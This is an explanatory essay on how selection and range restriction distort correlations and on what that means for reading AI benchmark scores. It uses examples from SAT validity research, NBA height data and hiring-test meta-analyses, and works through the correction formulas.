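# Selection effects and range restriction in interpreting AI capability benchmarks

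## What does selection have to do with reading a benchmark score?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same set to many AI models and compare the results. Each question or task, such as a multiple-choice law question or a bug to repair in real software, is called an item. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of items a model gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments use them as a guide to what the model can do.

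Every benchmark score reflects choices that have little to do with the model itself: which models to compare, which items to keep, which kinds of task to turn into benchmarks, and which results to publish. Statisticians call this selection. It can weaken or strengthen the link between a score and wider ability, and in some cases reverse it. Psychologists ran into this problem long ago with exams and hiring tests, and they developed most of the tools for dealing with it.

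### From "45% correct" to "competent"

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes every AI evaluation as a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell records how that model did on that item, and accuracy is the average across a row. The paper's table for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge questions, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. Its table for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, has 134 rows and 500 columns. Each row in that table represents a model together with its scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model use tools and recover from errors, so the score depends partly on the scaffold.

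Suppose a model solves 45% of the 200 items in a chemistry benchmark. Read literally, the score means 90 right answers, which takes no theory to interpret. A slightly bolder reading is that the model would also solve about 45% of other chemistry questions of the same kind. *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) February 2026 summary of Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), calls performance on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and performance across the broader universe of similar questions generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate. With 200 items, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, and NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

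That margin of seven points is valid only if the 200 items are a random draw from all similar questions. Benchmark builders rarely draw at random. If they threw out the questions that models found easy, 45% is too low an estimate for chemistry questions in general, and adding more items chosen the same way would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

Going from "similar questions" to "good at chemistry" is a longer step. Skill at chemistry is a construct, an ability that the test's makers want to measure but nobody can observe directly. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that passes 430 of 500 items. Concluding that the model has strong reasoning ability means claiming that it would also succeed on differently worded items, in other task formats and under the conditions in which people will use it. The last step, to "broadly competent",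 is longer still because it includes subjects the benchmark doesn't cover. Each step needs its own evidence, which the 45% score doesn't provide. People often take all the steps at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers commonly treat a good result on a mathematics benchmark as general mathematical reasoning ability.

### Why an exam result is informative about a person

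People make the same inference from school exams, with better reason. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, is a good example because its owner has published research testing that inference. The construct is something like readiness for college. The criterion, the outcome outside the test that the score should predict, is the average grade in the first year of college. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts the criterion. In *Validity of the SAT for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019) matched the scores of 223,858 students at 171 colleges with their first-year grades. Students who scored between 800 and 990 averaged 2.50, while those who scored between 1400 and 1600 averaged 3.51, a full letter grade higher.

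A correlation summarizes a pattern like this as a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means the two quantities rise together along an exact straight line, 0 means they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means one tends to fall as the other rises. Within colleges, the correlation between SAT scores and first-year grades averaged 0.32.

That looks modest, partly because of selection. The study could only include students whom a college had admitted, since the others had no college grades. Their scores varied less than those of SAT takers in general, as the standard deviation shows. It measures how far scores typically lie from their average. Among the 1.7 million school leavers of 2017 who took the SAT, the average was 1060 and the standard deviation 195, so about two thirds of the scores lie between 865 and 1255 if the scores follow a bell curve. Among the students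 in the study, the average was 1187 and the standard deviation only 163. The weaker candidates were mostly missing, and the colleges that took part were also choosier than American colleges in general. The 1.7 million are the reference population, the full set of people that the claim about the SAT concerns, before any college selects among them. For them, Westrick and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.51 after correcting for range restriction, the change in a correlation that comes from studying cases that vary less than the reference population. The estimate deserves some caution because it comes from the test's owner and concerns students whose college grades nobody observed, but an upward correction is standard in admissions research.

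Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than measurement error. If students sat the SAT again next week and came out in nearly the same order, its reliability would be high. But reliability alone proves little about what the scores mean. A teacher whose pupils came out in the same order on two spelling tests would still know almost nothing about their arithmetic.

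An SAT score is informative because researchers have checked such scores against later results. The check holds for the population they studied, so they repeat it for a new one. College Board, which owns the SAT, lists separate studies in *SAT Validity* on international students at American colleges and on students at universities outside the United States. Texas required a study by law. Researchers at Texas A&M carried it out with SAT results from more than 117,000 people at 14 public universities, according to College Board's *SAT Ranked Best College Entrance Exam in Texas Study* (2026). A seven-year-old could sit the SAT and receive a score, but Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) remark in *Position* that nobody would use the exam that way, because its makers built it for older adolescents. They argue that the same caution applies, with more force, when an AI model sits a human exam.

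Benchmarks made for AI mostly lack this groundwork. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated for the construct they are supposed to measure. The makers of a new benchmark can compare it with older ones, but those may be invalid too. The reference population is also unclear, since it might be every language model ever released or only the frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, uses the term "user norms" for statistics on a group that represents no well-defined population, such as everyone who happened to take a test in a certain period. Statistics from an AI leaderboard fit that description rather well.

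### Height and scoring in professional basketball

Height is a big advantage in basketball. FanSided (2017) estimated that only about 250 American men aged 19 to 35 are at least 6 foot 10 (2.08 metres), and counted 47 players that tall in the NBA. On those figures, a man of that height has roughly a 19% chance of being on an NBA team, compared with at best about 1 in 71,000 for American men of that age in general.

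SCORE Network's *Berkson's Bias* (2026), a statistics teaching module, compares basketball players' height with their offensive rating, a measure of how efficiently they produce points. The correlation is modest and positive among all male college players, but it disappears and may even turn negative among those drafted by NBA teams. Someone who looked only at professionals could therefore easily conclude that height is useless. The essay *Berkson's Paradox* cites a similar example from the writer David Epstein, in which height correlates negatively with points scored among NBA players.

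This happens because the league selects for both height and skill. A seven-foot man may earn a place with ordinary shooting, while a man of 5 foot 10 has to be superb at nearly everything else. Short men with ordinary skills never reach the league, so they are missing from the data. Among the men who do get in, the shorter ones are on average more skilled, which hides the advantage of height without reducing it.

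Whether this is a mistake depends on the claim. *What Predicts NBA Success?*, a 2014 Scientific American column, describes a study of more than 300 draft prospects by the psychologists Jerad Moxley and Tyler Towne. Measures such as arm span and agility predicted how early teams picked a player, but they did not separate productive professionals from unproductive ones once the researchers accounted for earlier performance. A scout choosing among prospects can use that finding, because prospects are the population he cares about, but a parent wondering whether height matters in basketball should ignore it. Similarly, comparing only the ten strongest AI models may help someone choose among those ten, but it can badly mislead them about what the benchmark measures across models in general.

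### Four places where selection enters

The table of models and items is a convenient map, because each kind of selection affects a different part of it.

The choice of models determines the rows in a table of benchmark scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has listed more than 4,500 of them on its Open LLM Leaderboard, according to Sühr and colleagues. The NIST analysis covered 22 frontier models. A correlation between two benchmarks across thousands of models, good and bad, measures something different from one across 22 strong models, so there is no reason to expect the two correlations to be equal.

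A benchmark score depends on which items the builders kept. MMLU, an older benchmark of knowledge questions, has 1,763 questions in law and 303 in chemistry, so a simple average across questions rewards a model good at law far more than one good at chemistry. Sühr and colleagues note that there is no prior reason to think law is a better sign of general intelligence. Builders can also skew scores on purpose, for instance by adversarial filtering, which keeps only the items that one or more chosen models answer incorrectly.

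Selection also affects which benchmarks exist, and many human tasks never become benchmarks. Truong and Koyejo complain that benchmark builders start from data that is easy to collect and annotate, and seldom from a considered list of what the ability includes. In their example, a coding benchmark may consist entirely of short functions to complete, leaving debugging, design and code review untested. A model could improve quickly on tasks that have benchmarks and slowly on others, and the published scores would show only the quick improvement. In draft guidance announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST recommends automated benchmarks when time, expertise or money is short, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

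Finally, the public sees only the results that somebody produced and released. LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, has a table of 72 models by 1,055 problems that is 88.8% full. The gaps follow a pattern because older models, which tend to be less capable, ran only on the 713 or 880 problems available at the time. Truong and Koyejo warn against treating such gaps as random. Readers can see these gaps in the table, but they would not see what was missing if a developer ran forty benchmarks and announced only the fifteen most flattering results.

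### Contamination and saturation are different problems

Contamination, one of two problems often confused with selection, occurs when test items appear in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce memorized answers. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark with perfectly stable rankings whose top models had trained on the website that supplied the items. The remedy is to keep items secret or use new ones. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a NIST testing program announced in July 2026 withholds its data from developers for this reason. Secrecy does not remove selection effects, since a hidden item may still have been chosen because certain models failed it.

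A benchmark is saturated when most models get nearly every item right, so its scores no longer distinguish between them. Scores also bunch together when an analyst compares only strong models, but in saturation the cause is a shortage of hard items, and the models may still differ a great deal in ability. Benchmark builders usually respond by choosing a harder set of items, which introduces a new selection.

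## How does selecting the test-takers change a correlation?

Selecting people changes the correlations found among them. The statistician Karl Pearson published formulas to correct for this in 1903, and the psychologist Robert Thorndike set out the versions now in common use in 1949. For example, an employer who tests 500 applicants and hires 50 can correlate test scores with job performance only for those 50, because the employer never learns how the other 450 would have performed. A researcher who compares two benchmarks across only the strongest AI models has the same kind of data, although someone could usually still run the weaker models.

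### Hiring the top tenth

Suppose that among all applicants, test scores and later job performance both average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that the two correlate at 0.80. Here ρ (rho) is the correlation among all applicants, the reference population, and r is the correlation in the selected group. The best straight-line prediction of performance has a slope of 0.8, meaning it rises by 0.8 points for each extra point on the test. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.80²) = 6 points.

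Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of unrelated parts add. Performance has a variance of 100. The part that the test predicts has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, so it contributes 64, and the prediction errors contribute the other 36.

Now the employer hires only the top tenth on the test. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation among the new employees is 4.11 points. Dividing by the original 10 gives an SD ratio, u, of about 0.41. The slope stays the same, since a person who scored 70 has an expected performance of 66 whether or not the low scorers are in the data. The misses also keep their standard deviation of 6, because the employer looked only at test scores and could not pick people who would beat their prediction. Only the predictable part shrinks, to 0.8 × 4.11 = 3.29 points. Its variance is now 10.8, and adding the misses'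 variance of 36 gives a total of 46.8, so the standard deviation of performance among the employees is 6.84. The correlation is the standard deviation of the predictable part divided by that of the whole, which is 3.29 / 6.84, or 0.48.

In symbols, with the standard deviation of performance set to 1, the predictable part shrinks from ρ to ρu while the misses keep their variance of 1 − ρ². That gives the formula for direct range restriction, meaning selection on the test itself:

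r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Le and Schmidt's *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* lists the values of u for three degrees of selectivity. The formula converts these values into correlations.

| Share of applicants kept | u | r if ρ = 0.80 | r if ρ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 0.844 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Top 50% | 0.603 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 0.411 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

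A manager who saw only the 0.48 might make the mistake of dropping the test as mediocre. The people hired with it perform at 64 on average, 14 points above the average applicant, and it still predicts each person's performance to within the same 6 points.

Still, the 0.48 is accurate for the employees. The test does little to tell them apart, even though it was very useful in choosing them. Without the score, the best guess for any employee is the group's average, which typically misses by 6.84 points. Knowing the score reduces that error only to 6, whereas among all applicants it reduces the error from 10 to 6.

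*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) points out that selection always distorts a correlation but does not change the slope when the selection is direct or the test measures without error. An unchanged slope is useful to anyone who has the raw data.

By the same formula, the correlation rises when the group studied varies more than the reference population, which makes u greater than 1. A correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.65 when u is 1.5, which could happen if a study of current AI models also included tiny, obsolete ones.

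### Working back to the full population

Turned around, the formula estimates ρ from r. Psychologists know this version as Thorndike's Case II:

ρ = r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²))

Putting in r = 0.48 and u = 0.41 returns 0.80.

The calculation assumes linearity and equal scatter. Linearity means that the slope is the same among low scorers as among high scorers, and equal scatter means that predictions miss by as much at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Both assumptions concern people whose later performance nobody saw, so data from the selected group cannot confirm them. Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel (2016), in *A Comparison of Three Approaches*, ran 5,000 simulated selections with 500 applicants each and found Case II accurate when selection was direct. They drew the data from bell-shaped distributions, for which both assumptions hold by construction.

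Benchmark scores don't fit the correction's assumptions of constant slope and scatter. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so as models approach that ceiling, the slope flattens and the scatter shrinks. The flatter slope makes the corrected correlation too low, while the smaller scatter makes it too high. These two errors are unlikely to cancel.

Pfaffel and colleagues also treated the unseen results as missing data. They used two standard statistical methods that estimate what the complete table would probably look like from all available cases, including the test scores of rejected applicants. These methods did as well as Case II under direct selection, and were more precise than Thorndike's formula for selection on another variable.

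### Selection on something other than the test

Employers rarely hire on one test score. They read letters and hold interviews, and people also decide for themselves where to apply. When selection works through a third variable, psychologists speak of indirect range restriction. Call the test x, the criterion y and the basis of selection z. If k = 1 − u² is the share of the variance of z that selection removes, then

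r = (ρxy − ρxz ρyz k) / √((1 − ρxz² k)(1 − ρyz² k))

Here ρxz is the correlation between the test (x) and the basis of selection (z) among all applicants, and the other two symbols are defined the same way. If z is the test itself, the formula reduces to the one for direct restriction. Otherwise, how much selection distorts the correlation depends on how closely z is related to both x and y.

Selecting the test-takers often changes a correlation only slightly. *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations* (Sackett, Lievens and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which x, y and z all correlate with one another at 0.50. Keeping the top half on x lowers the correlation between x and y to 0.33, while keeping the top half on z lowers it only to 0.41.

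The spread of test scores changes even less. Its SD ratio is √(1 − ρxz² k), which is 0.90 when the test and the basis of selection correlate at 0.50 and the employer keeps the top 30%. An analyst who saw that scores vary nearly as much in the selected group as among applicants might infer that there was hardly any selection, even though the employer rejected 70% of applicants.

Thorndike's Case III corrects for indirect restriction, but it needs data on z. Le and Schmidt explain that analysts can seldom use it because z is typically a mixture of recommendation letters, personal judgments and self-selection that nobody recorded as a number. Many researchers have therefore used Case II instead, which usually gives a correlation that is too low. In 2006 John Hunter, Schmidt and Le offered a procedure that doesn't need data on z. It estimates how much selection narrowed the range of the underlying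 ability, rather than the observed scores, and puts that SD ratio into the Case II formula. It assumes that z affects later performance only through the ability the test measures. Le and Schmidt simulated cases in which this assumption fails and report that the procedure was still more accurate than plain Case II.

### Measurement error in a narrow group

Selection also lowers reliability. Take a test with a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100, and a reliability of 0.90. Real differences account for 90 of the 100 and measurement error for 10. In a group with u = 0.41 the total variance is only 17. The test is as noisy as ever, so error still makes up 10 of the 17 and real differences just 7. Reliability has fallen from 0.90 to 0.41. The general formula is

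reliability in the group = 1 − (1 − reliability in the population) / u²

With the top half (u = 0.60) the reliability would be 0.72, and with the top 90% it would be 0.86.

The calculation applies to a group selected on other grounds and then tested afresh, such as AI models chosen for their strong reputations and then run on a new benchmark. If the selection used the scores under study, the group's members were chosen partly because measurement errors raised their scores, and the calculation is different. In either case, a reliability figure from a wide population does not carry over to a narrow one. A test that ranks all applicants well may rank the best of them only slightly better than chance, and two such tests can correlate only weakly among those applicants, whatever they measure.

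### When strength in one thing makes up for weakness in another

Selection can also turn a positive correlation negative, rather than just weakening it, when the selectors add up several qualities, so that a surplus in one makes up for a shortfall in another. This is compensatory selection, also known to statisticians as Berkson's paradox or collider bias. It is why height and skill are negatively correlated among NBA players.

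Suppose mathematics and writing scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at +0.50 among a school's applicants. The school admits the top tenth on the sum of the two scores. The effect on the correlation is easiest to see through the sum and the difference of the scores. Among applicants, the sum has a variance of 2 × (1 + 0.50) = 3 and the difference has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.50) = 1. A positive correlation here means that applicants differ more in their overall level than in the gap between their two scores.

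Admission cuts the variance of the sum to 17% of its original value, or 0.51. The variance of the difference stays at 1, because when scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, a student's sum doesn't predict the difference between their two scores. The difference now varies more than the sum, so the correlation among admitted students is negative. It equals (0.51 − 1) / (0.51 + 1), or about −0.33.

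Replacing 0.50 with any correlation ρ gives

r = ((1 + ρ)u² − (1 − ρ)) / ((1 + ρ)u² + (1 − ρ))

where u is the SD ratio of the sum. For abilities that correlate at +0.50, the sign flips once the school admits fewer than about 44% of applicants. Abilities that go together more closely are harder to reverse. At +0.90, admitting the top tenth lowers the correlation to +0.53 and no further. Two benchmarks can trade places in the same way when somebody compares only AI models of high overall strength, provided that the link between them is loose enough to begin with.

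Sackett and colleagues found matching results when they simulated selecting the top half. A correlation of 0.50 fell to 0.05, and one of zero fell to −0.47. The size of the drop depended greatly on the selection method. When they gave one ability three times the weight of the other, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.13, and with ten times the weight it fell to 0.25. They also tried two hurdles, removing the weakest candidates on one ability and then the weakest of the remainder on the other, so that a candidate who failed the first hurdle could not make up for it on the second. The correlation then fell only to 0.35, even though they again kept half.

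Correcting the correlation with the wrong formula barely helps. In the simulation, the spread of each ability shrank only to 0.75 of its original size, so the Case II formula raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.07. The formula for indirect restriction, using the actual sums, restored it to 0.50.

The same paper gives a real example from admission to medical and dental studies in Belgium. Applicants took a test of science knowledge, a test of general cognitive ability and two other assessments, and about 30% passed on a combined score. Among the 1,787 who passed and enrolled, science knowledge correlated with cognitive ability at only 0.13. This was surprisingly low, because decades of research had found the two to be closely related. Here the researchers had the combined score that decided admission, and the correction raised the correlation to 0.46, whereas Case II would have raised it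 only to 0.16.

### The puzzle of graduate admissions

Sackett and colleagues credit the psychologist Robyn Dawes with observing these sign changes in 1971. In 1975 he applied the point to graduate admissions. American graduate schools ask for scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), yet among the students they admit, the scores are often only weakly related to later success.

Some of this comes from the narrower range of scores among the people selected. *How selective are psychology graduate programs?* covers 253 doctoral programs and reports that psychology PhD programs admitted 11% of applicants on average. If they had chosen on GRE scores alone, u, the ratio of the standard deviation among admitted students to that among all applicants, would have been about 0.42. But departments also weigh grades, letters and personal statements, so strength in these can make up for a lower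 GRE score.

Huber, Cohen and Staub simulated ten million applicants in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*. In their basic set-up, four hidden qualities contribute equally to the chance of completing a degree, and each of the four parts of an application (test, grades, letters and statement) measures one of them. They compared admitting everyone, admitting the top tenth on the sum of all four parts, and admitting the top tenth on the sum without the test. In another version, the test scores were random numbers.

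The same logic applies to bell-shaped scores. Suppose the four qualities are unrelated to each other and together correlate at 0.60 with a numerical measure of success. Among all applicants, a valid test then correlates with success at 0.30 and a worthless one at zero. Among students admitted on the sum of all four parts, the valid test's correlation falls to 0.07. The worthless test's correlation falls to −0.23, because students who got in thanks to a high score on it tend to be weaker in the three parts that predict success.

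That is the basis for the paradoxical claim in the paper's subtitle, that a lack of correlation between test scores and success is evidence that the test works. If the test were useless, the correlation should be negative. This argument is sound only if the committee used the scores. If the committee ignored them, the useless test would have zero correlation with success among the admitted, and the valid one would have a correlation of 0.34, slightly higher than among applicants because selection has made students more alike in the other three qualities. A correlation near zero could therefore come from a good test that the committee relied on or a useless one that it ignored, and we can't tell which without knowing how the committee decided.

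Huber and colleagues distinguish compensatory selection from a narrow range of scores. In their simulations, rejecting 5% of applicants was enough to produce spurious correlations, even though the admitted students' test scores could still cover most of the scale. The NBA is a real example. Height fails to predict scoring there, although players in the 2018 season ranged from 5 foot 9 to 7 foot 3. Height also failed to predict success among guards, forwards and centers taken separately.

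They also write that they know of no technique that can correct for the effect. The Belgian case is a counterexample, but a special one, because the admissions process there produced a number that could be used in the correction formula. When a committee decides by discussion, there is no such number.

### A dispute over hiring tests

In hiring research, the choice of correction has changed which methods of choosing employees appear to work best. A much-cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter gave a predictive validity of 0.51 for both cognitive ability tests and structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. Both figures came from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and were corrected for range restriction and unreliable ratings of job performance.

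Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that researchers, including themselves, had been overcorrecting for decades. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares the old and new estimates. Structured interviews drop from 0.51 to 0.42 and now rank first. Cognitive ability tests drop from 0.51 to 0.31, unstructured interviews from 0.38 to 0.19, and work samples, in which candidates carry out part of the job, from 0.54 to 0.33. Some of the changes reflect newer data, but the large ones come mostly from changing the corrections.

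The argument concerns where u comes from. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the new employees' performance, so they can calculate u by comparing the spread of scores before and after hiring. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work for the company, so the spread among the original applicants is unknown. About 80% of studies are concurrent. Meta-analysts had typically taken the average u from the few studies that reported one and applied it to all the studies.

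Sackett and colleagues object that the two kinds of study differ in how much selection they contain. Current employees got their jobs on a basis other than the test under study, so the restriction is indirect and usually mild. If that basis correlates with the test at 0.50 or less, and the company hired more than a tenth of its applicants, the SD ratio of the test scores stays at 0.90 or above. One of their examples is a European meta-analysis of 120 studies of cognitive tests, which had SD ratios for 20 of the studies. Correcting for restriction and for unreliable performance ratings raised the average correlation from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

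Critics answered quickly. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, make three objections:

- The basis on which employees got their jobs may correlate with the test at as much as 0.90.
- Companies that hire 30% of applicants or fewer are not unusual.
- A reanalysis of figures in the 2022 paper itself points to more restriction in concurrent studies than its authors allowed.

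In their separate commentary, Oh, Mendoza and Le add that published values of u for cognitive tests average around 0.70. They also cite older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found similar validities, which would be surprising if only predictive studies had much restriction. They point out that leaving a correlation uncorrected is also an assumption, because it sets u at exactly 1.

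In their reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) endorse correction whenever the necessary information is available, and hold that the settings their critics describe are real but uncommon. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, raise the separate objection that the new ranking mixes corrected and uncorrected values. One method could rank above another simply because only one of the two was corrected. This objection holds even if every decision not to correct was prudent.

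Both camps accept the formulas but disagree about the size of u when there are no records of the other applicants, and the evidence conflicts. The 0.51 for cognitive tests goes back to Hunter's 1983 analysis of a large US government data set, which found a u of 0.67. Hunter compared the employees in each job with employees pooled across all jobs, a wider group than the people who apply for any one job. According to a study that both camps cite, applicants for a given job vary about 10% less than the workforce as a whole. Adjusting for this raises Hunter's u to 0.74, still far below 0.90. Yet 264 later studies that followed the same procedure gave a u of 0.94. Sackett and colleagues have the better case when nobody knows how a group of employees was chosen, because a borrowed correction may then do more harm than none. But their figure of 0.31 is best read as a cautious estimate that may be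 somewhat low.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) also reports a lower figure. Its abstract puts the corrected validity of cognitive tests at 0.22 in studies from this century. Changes in jobs may explain the drop as much as statistics do.

### Checking the formulas against a known answer

Researchers usually can't check whether a correction worked, because they don't know the full population's correlation. Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017), in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, found an exception. In 1947 researchers in Scotland gave an ability test to almost every child born in 1936, 70,805 in all. They studied more closely a representative group of 1,208 born on the first day of an even-numbered month, called the 6-Day Sample. These children took a second ability test, and teachers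 rated their personalities. Some 65 years later another team traced the survivors and invited them to a follow-up, which 171 completed. As children, these 171 had scored well above the rest on both tests.

Johnson and colleagues could therefore calculate correlations between childhood measures among the 171, correct them, and compare the results with the correlations in the whole sample. The measures included the two ability tests, teachers' ratings of originality and self-confidence, and height. The uncorrected correlations among the 171 were mostly much lower than in the whole sample, as the theory predicts. The corrected correlations did not match the whole-sample values well. For one ability test, some were too large and others too small, while for the other test all were too small.

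This happened because scores on the second test had a somewhat longer tail at the top than at the bottom, so removing low scorers hardly changed the standard deviation. With u close to 1, the formulas made almost no correction, although the correlations had clearly fallen. Most researchers would have ignored a skew this mild.

The team then simulated a similar selection in a second data set, of 436 people who had taken 42 ability tests for a study of twins reared apart. About two thirds of the correlations were higher in the selected groups than in the full one. Some of that must be chance, because in a group of 171, sampling error alone typically moves a correlation of 0.30 by about 0.07 in either direction, which is more than we would expect from mild selection. Still, this simulation was far more realistic than ones that use perfect bell curves. Estimates based on missing-data methods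 were slightly better than those from the classic formulas, but they also missed the true values.

### Which population, and which u?

Even with well-behaved data, a correction is accurate only if its u is accurate, and u is defined only relative to a reference population. For example, Sackett and colleagues cite SAT data from 174 American colleges that recorded the scores of both applicants and enrolled students. On average, u was 0.83. An analyst who knew only that these colleges made offers to 62% of applicants, and assumed that they chose on SAT scores alone, would have estimated u at 0.65.

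The correlation between SAT scores and first-year grades within colleges is 0.32. Correcting it with the measured u gives 0.38, and with the assumed u, 0.46. College Board's figure of 0.51 is higher because it covers all test-takers, who are a broader group than the applicants to any one college. The 0.51 is more useful to a student who wants to know how much SAT scores mean in general, but an admissions office comparing its own applicants would do better with 0.38.

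The choice of population matters just as much for AI models. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.30 across a set of frontier models. If the reference population is the models that companies currently sell, u might be 0.9, and the corrected correlation would be 0.33. For all models released in the past two years, u might be 0.6 and the corrected correlation 0.46. For every language model ever published, u might be 0.4 and the corrected correlation 0.62. These values of u are invented, but the corrected correlations are calculated from them. If a paper reports a corrected correlation without its reference population and u, readers can't tell which population it describes or how much the correction changed it.

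## Do models that score well on one benchmark score well on others?

Models that score well on one benchmark generally score well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects two at a time, using the models that had scores on both. The median rank correlation, which compares the order of the models and ignores the distances between their scores, was 0.73 across all pairs. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark. This makes it harder to claim that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematics in particular.

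In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even very different ones. He proposed a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*).

A general factor usually accounts for a larger share of the variance in language models' scores. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for one in the scores of 591 open models on 12 tests. They chose the models from a pool of 3,862 to avoid near-duplicates. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*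 (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

### One number for every model

Epoch has built a single scale on this regularity, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The problem it addresses is that few models have scores on the same benchmarks. Old models never took the new tests, and nobody bothers to run new models on the old ones. But many models overlap on some benchmarks, and those overlaps make it possible to work out which benchmarks are harder and to put everything on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

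expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models near its difficulty but worse at separating other models, because those models score close to 0% or 100%.

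Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores and not release dates or computing power. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index now combines 41 benchmarks. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

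The index can't show that ability has one dimension, because the equation gives each model only one number. Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" does not capture everything and that they chose it for simplicity. They can still check how well one number reproduces the scores, and it does so rather well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average.

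The index also agrees with other measures, but such agreement is easy to achieve. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) describes a separate capability scale that has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index across 504 models, and of 0.88 with release date across 757. The paper notes that "almost any competent capability measure" would pass such checks. A scale that did little more than rank newer models above older ones would also do well on these checks.

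### Mixing old models with new ones

Suppose that scores on a coding benchmark and a science benchmark correlate at only 0.30 among models released in the same half-year. On each benchmark, a model's score typically differs from the average for its half-year by 5 points. These averages rise in step on both benchmarks from one half-year to the next, and typically differ from the overall average by 10 points. An analyst then calculates the correlation across models from all the half-years.

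The variance of each benchmark is 5² = 25 within generations plus 10² = 100 between them, or 125 in total. Covariance, which measures how far two sets of scores move together, splits in the same way. Within generations it is 0.30 × 25 = 7.5. Between generations it is the full 100, because the averages move in step. Since both benchmarks have the same variance, the pooled correlation is the total covariance divided by that variance:

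(7.5 + 100) / (25 + 100) = 0.86

The models themselves have not changed. Two models from the same period are as hard to tell apart as before, and 0.30 is still the right figure for them.

The pooled correlation is (r + k²) / (1 + k²), where r is the correlation within a generation and k is the spread between generations divided by the spread within one. The table gives some values.

| Spread between generations, relative to spread within one | Pooled, if r = −0.30 | Pooled, if r = 0 | Pooled, if r = 0.30 |
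|---|---|---|---|
| Half | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Equal | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Twice | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Three times | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

We can infer very little about models of the same generation from a pooled correlation alone. Suppose the generation averages on two benchmarks correlate perfectly. If the spread between generations is twice the spread within them, benchmarks that are uncorrelated within generations still correlate at 0.80 when pooled. A pooled correlation of 0.73 could come from a correlation of 0.46 within generations if the two spreads are equal, or from −0.35 if the spread between generations is twice as large. If the generation averages correlated at 0.90 instead, that −0.35 would become +0.05.

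The standard correction for range restriction, Thorndike's Case II, would raise the correlation from 0.30 to 0.58, still well short of 0.86. It assumes the same slope for all models, but here the slope is much steeper between generations than within them.

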